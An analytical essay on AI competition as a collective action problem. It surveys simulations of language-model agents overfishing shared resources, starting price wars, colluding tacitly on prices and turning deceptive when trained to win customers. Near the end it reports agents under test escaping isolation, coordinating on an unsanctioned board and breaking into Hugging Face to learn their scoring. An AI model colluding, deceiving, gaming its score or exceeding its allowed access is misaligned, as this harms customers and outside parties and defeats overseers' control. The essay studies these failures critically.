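The companies that build AI also compete. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that AI development is a collective action problem and harder to solve than nuclear arms control, partly because outsiders can't easily verify what a developer is doing. One of Dasdan's conditions is that each developer gains more by racing ahead, whatever the others do. This was true of the fishing boats but may not be of a developer that could lose control of what it builds.

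Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both keep to a limit and 1 if both race. A developer that keeps to the limit alone earns nothing. One that races alone earns 4 if it keeps control of its system and nothing if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 3.6 on average, so each developer would race even if it were sure that the other would not. With a 40% chance, racing alone is worth only 2.4. The game is then a stag hunt, and a developer should keep to the limit if it thinks the other is more than 62.5% likely to do so. Two developers that disagree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether trusting each other is enough reason to keep to the limit.

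Developers that think the risk is high could try to agree on a limit on how capable their models may become. They would need a way to measure capability, and a developer could exploit any measure that left something out. If they capped the computing power each could use to train a model, a developer could stay under the cap and still build a more capable model with better data or training methods, much as American utilities met limits on local pollution by building taller chimneys.

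Even with a better measure, a limit would have to be enforced. Published figures help developers that would hold back if they trusted the others, but they do little to restrain a developer that would race anyway. Deterring that developer would take a penalty larger than its gain from racing. The limit would also have to cover every leading developer, in China as well as in the United States, because a company outside the agreement gains most when its rivals slow down. Someone other than the developers would have to judge compliance, because a developer that judged itself would have a reason to be lenient.

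## Tests with AI agents and pricing algorithms

Companies already use AI agents to set prices, sell goods and write software, so researchers can test how groups of these agents behave as well as theorize about it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In these, as in Plott's experiments with people, the experimenter knows the best possible outcome. The experimenter can also rerun the same market with a different AI model.

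### Shared resources

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test that many later studies build on. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. The agents can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but catching 20 tons each empties the lake in one month. Two other versions replace the lake, one with a pasture and the other with a polluted river.

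Most of the models available at the time never sustained the resource for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 8 of 15 runs. The weakest emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent caught 20 tons when each could have caught 120 over the year by showing restraint. With only 15 runs, GPT-4o's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%, if the runs were independent and had the same odds of success.

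Much of this failure came from poor understanding. In a separate test without discussion, Piatti and colleagues asked models how much to catch, and the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models better at working out the sustainable catch made the resource last longer. In this respect, the models were more like the people who mismanaged Moxnes's reindeer than Plott's well-informed traders.

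Newer models do better among equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports results for six models in a similar game with four agents, and five of them kept the resource going in every run. This game is also easier, because each agent receives a share of whatever remains in the pool every round, so agents benefit immediately from restraint. Borah then made one of the four agents a "king", which moved last and could take everything that was left. Four of the six models failed in every run with a king. GPT-5 was one of them, although it had always succeeded among equals and with a "boss" that moved last but had the same catch limit as everyone else. Removing that limit therefore caused its groups to fail.

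*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested how much scarcity it takes to cause a collapse. Four copies of a model each manage an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using their own batteries, the four users together need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve. The reserve can hold 60 kWh, starts at 30 kWh and refills fastest at that level. The table gives the average shortfall below 30 kWh over 24 rounds, with ten runs for each figure.

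| Most the reserve can refill in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The scarcity in the last row is mild. The reserve would have stayed half full if each user had given up about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its demand. But the agents almost emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and then had to buy power from the grid.

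Each agent's instructions were to keep its own supply going, but selfishness alone doesn't explain the damage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish users would do under the same rules. Users who valued the next round at 95% of the present one preserved the reserve, while users who valued it at 90% drained it. The AI agents therefore behaved like impatient users. The experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate without a way to talk.

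### When users copy whoever earns most

The agents in these games kept the same instructions throughout, but a person whose AI assistant does badly can switch to another one. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such switching in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy for one of three games and then write it as a program. In one game players could contribute to a public good, in another they had to reach a shared target, and in the third they harvested a common resource. Half of the requests asked for a strategy that would serve the group, and half for one that would serve the user. The models produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, goal and game, or 9,216 in all.

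Programs take little computing power to run, so Willis and colleagues could put as many as 256 in one group. Groups generally did worse as the share of selfish strategies rose. But when 64 of Gemini's strategies shared the common resource, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare, even when all of them came from a request to serve the group.

The next simulation had 512 users, who played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user repeatedly compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and tended to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more.

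| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare achieved, groups of 4 | Welfare achieved, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared target | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The public good game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes gives up 1, and the group receives 2 to share equally. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 random groups of 4 consists entirely of such users, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64. The high earnings of these groups attract imitators.

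The same mechanism lets a company grow at the expense of a more scrupulous rival, and it works even if nobody wants the outcome. Willis and colleagues partly built it into their simulation by assuming that users cared only about earnings, had no brand loyalty, and could neither talk nor punish anyone. The strength of the drift depended on how readily users reacted to differences in earnings, though larger groups still carried a greater risk. Willis and colleagues present the result as a sign of danger rather than a forecast.

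### Price wars and price fixing

Competition between sellers can go wrong in two opposite ways. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found one of them, ruinous price-cutting, in *Agent Bazaar*. In their simulation, five firms run by copies of the same AI model sell the same good for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive daily, and each compares three firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash closes permanently.

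| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivor then charged more than three times the cost. Each row averages only three runs, so 87% means 13 firms out of 15. Firms in the same market also tend to fail together. The game is also harsh because its formula taxes firms' cash at 5% a day. A firm that starts with $500 and sells nothing goes bankrupt in 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax.

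Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two sellers run by the model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price when instructed to maximise profit over a long period. The sellers could not send messages, and nobody had told them to collude.

A small example shows how this can happen without an agreement. Two sellers each have a cost of $1 a unit. If both charge $4, each sells 6 units and earns $18. If both charge $5, each sells 5 and earns $20. A seller that cuts its price to $4 while the other stays at $5 sells 7 units and earns $21. If the rival then charges $4 from the next period on, the seller that cut its price gains $1 once and earns $2 less in every later period than if both had stayed at $5. Keeping the price at $5 is therefore worthwhile for any seller that values profit in the next period at least a third as much as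 profit in this one.

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers to see what would break this arrangement.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
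| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |

Collusion is therefore hard to sustain among five sellers, the number in *Agent Bazaar*. Another difference is how many customers a price cut attracts. A seller that undercuts its rival in Keppo's theoretical model gains only some of the customers, whereas customers in *Agent Bazaar* always choose the cheapest firm they see. Suppose all five firms charge $2, so that each sells 6 units and earns $6 a day before overheads, and one then cuts its price by a cent.

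| Firms each customer compares | Units the cheapest firm sells | Its daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $5.94 |
| 3 | 18 | $17.82 |
| 5 | 30 | $29.70 |

Markets collapsed more often when customers compared more firms, a result that Karten and colleagues call counterintuitive. It fits the fact that a customer who looks at only one firm can't reward a lower price, so firms have no reason to cut theirs. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if every firm had instructions to keep its price above cost.

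These incentives don't fully explain the price wars. Even when customers see all five prices, a firm that values tomorrow's profit at least 80% as much as today's should avoid cutting its price if it expects the others to do the same. A firm that cared about the whole year would easily meet that threshold. Firms can also undercut each other without selling at a loss. A firm that does sell at a loss is either making a mistake or gambling that it can outlast the others. The agents may have been as short-sighted here as they were with the energy reserve. When customers compared three firms, all of Claude's firms survived, while most of Gemini's and GPT's failed. When customers compared all five, most of Claude's failed too.

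Observers could disagree about whether Claude's firms behaved well in the milder setting, with three firms compared. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each needs to charge about $1.33 to cover its costs, excluding the tax on cash. At a price of $1.94, every firm stayed in business, and Karten and colleagues treat this as a healthy market. A competition authority might ask why no firm offered a lower price.

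### Training models to win customers and votes

Agents in these markets use habits they learned in earlier training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou instead trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to beat a competitor. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, 20 simulated customers played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and the model learned from the winning pitch. El and Zou did the same with election messages and social media posts, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of harmful content before training and after the version of training that also taught the models to predict the audience's thoughts.

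| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product details mentioned no such material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing that had killed at least 78. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

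Nine of the ten figures rose, but most by a percentage point or two. El and Zou's most striking number, a 189% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's disinformation on social media fell. It is also unclear how often dishonesty won customers. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40%, but its share of simulated sales rose by only half a percentage point. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself and not from competition. Llama does seem to have become more persuasive, since people preferred its trained version's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

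### Systems in use

Companies used pricing software long before language models could run a shop. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested programs that try out prices and gradually favour the most profitable ones. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and to punish a rival's price cut for a while before returning to high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this result long seemed remote from practice because such programs often need a lot of training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models largely avoid these problems because they already have general knowledge of markets.

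German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. In 2024 Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). This suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations, because if it only helped a station understand its customers, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. However, Assad and colleagues had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

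Unlike pollution, these higher margins are not an externality, because they harm customers, who are party to the sale. More expensive petrol may reduce an externality slightly, because people drive less. The harm may still be unintended, since a station can buy the software just to save its manager time. This makes it hard to prosecute, because competition law generally requires an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a further risk from research by Affonso, in which online platforms and their sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, harming customers without any agreement.

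Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers collecting text and code to train AI accidentally took down some small code-hosting websites as they competed to download data. A site's capacity is a common-pool resource as long as its owner has no good way to keep crawlers out. A company that slowed its own crawler would leave more capacity for its rivals, just as an Alaskan salmon canner that spared fish left more for other canners. But most of the harm fell on the sites' owners and users rather than on the companies that sent the crawlers. This can happen without an AI agent deciding anything, so it is better evidence about competition between AI companies than about AI itself.

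The most serious case so far, which had little to do with markets, occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score the agents, rather than to steal the answers.

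This is the danger of a proxy objective on a large scale. The agents pursued information about a score and harmed a company outside the test. About 500 agents did not take part, but their abstention did not prevent the break-in. The case also complicates a hopeful result from GovSim, where groups that could not talk overused the resource by about 22% more than groups that could. Communication helps agents achieve a shared aim, whether that is preserving a lake they all depend on or breaking into somebody else's computers. The second aim harms outsiders, just as sellers who cooperate to keep prices high harm their customers.

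### Whether capability, rules or training helped

Greater capability can correct mistakes, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do profitable harm. More capable models did better when the problem was to understand a resource, as the strongest models did in GovSim. Extra reasoning helped less reliably. It cut Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest version of the energy game from 45.5% to 10.2%, but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. In markets, larger models didn't consistently do better. On Karten and colleagues' overall score for market health, a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 27 billion, and a model with 405 billion did worse than both. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, larger and smaller models colluded with each other about as well as models of equal size did.

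*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) tested whether agents could govern themselves. Five agents shared GovSim's lake, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. They could write laws, such as a catch limit, as short computer programs, and a law took effect if a majority voted for it. Rehm ran eight models five times in each setting.

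| Setting | Runs that lasted to the end with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Plenty of fish, no laws | 21 of 40 |
| Plenty of fish, with laws | 30 of 40 |
| Enough fish for only four agents, no laws | 0 of 40 |
| Enough fish for only four agents, with laws | 1 of 40 |
| The same, with laws and extended reasoning | 11 of 40 |
| The same, with laws and a treasury of 100 units | 11 of 40 |

Rehm made enough comparisons that the improvement under plenty could be due to chance. Under scarcity, extended reasoning helped only because agents more often proposed and passed laws that expelled members. The lake fell short by only 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game, and the treasury held enough to cover the gap. This allowed ten groups to keep all five agents alive, but 29 groups still failed.

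The votes depended heavily on wording. When agents considered a law that would remove them from a group facing fatal scarcity, 91% accepted it after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. In another test, a law that expelled a member passed 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and 55% if the removal would happen later. These swings are a reason for caution about every simulation described here, because most used one or a few sets of instructions, and a different prompt might have produced more or less restraint.

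Prompts improved outcomes in some studies but not in others. When Piatti and colleagues told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups lasted four months longer on average. But this also gave the agents the correct limit, so it may have worked by sparing them a calculation rather than by making them think about fairness. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Instructions to be truthful, however, did not prevent the deception in *Moloch's Bargain*. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which bans on collusion that appeared only in the prompt could fail under pressure to earn more, while rules enforced by an outside system reduced collusion. In Ostrom's experiments, by contrast, many of the students who shared a resource kept promises that nobody enforced.

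Competition authorities also have options that don't depend on an agent's instructions. Sellers with unequal data colluded less, which Keppo and colleagues see as support for limiting data sharing between rivals. Such sharing was the issue in a US government case against the rent-setting company RealPage. The researchers also favour a variety of pricing algorithms, because different kinds of agents had trouble keeping prices high together.

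Training can change a model's behaviour more deeply than a prompt can. Karten and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to keep its simulated firm alive and the market stable. Most firms that used the trained model survived, as did 68% of their competitors, none of which had survived before the training. The model scored highest of 20 on market health, but Karten and colleagues had designed both the score and the training, and the competitors were fixed copies of the untrained model. Customers paid for the stability, because prices settled near $2 for a good that cost firms $1.
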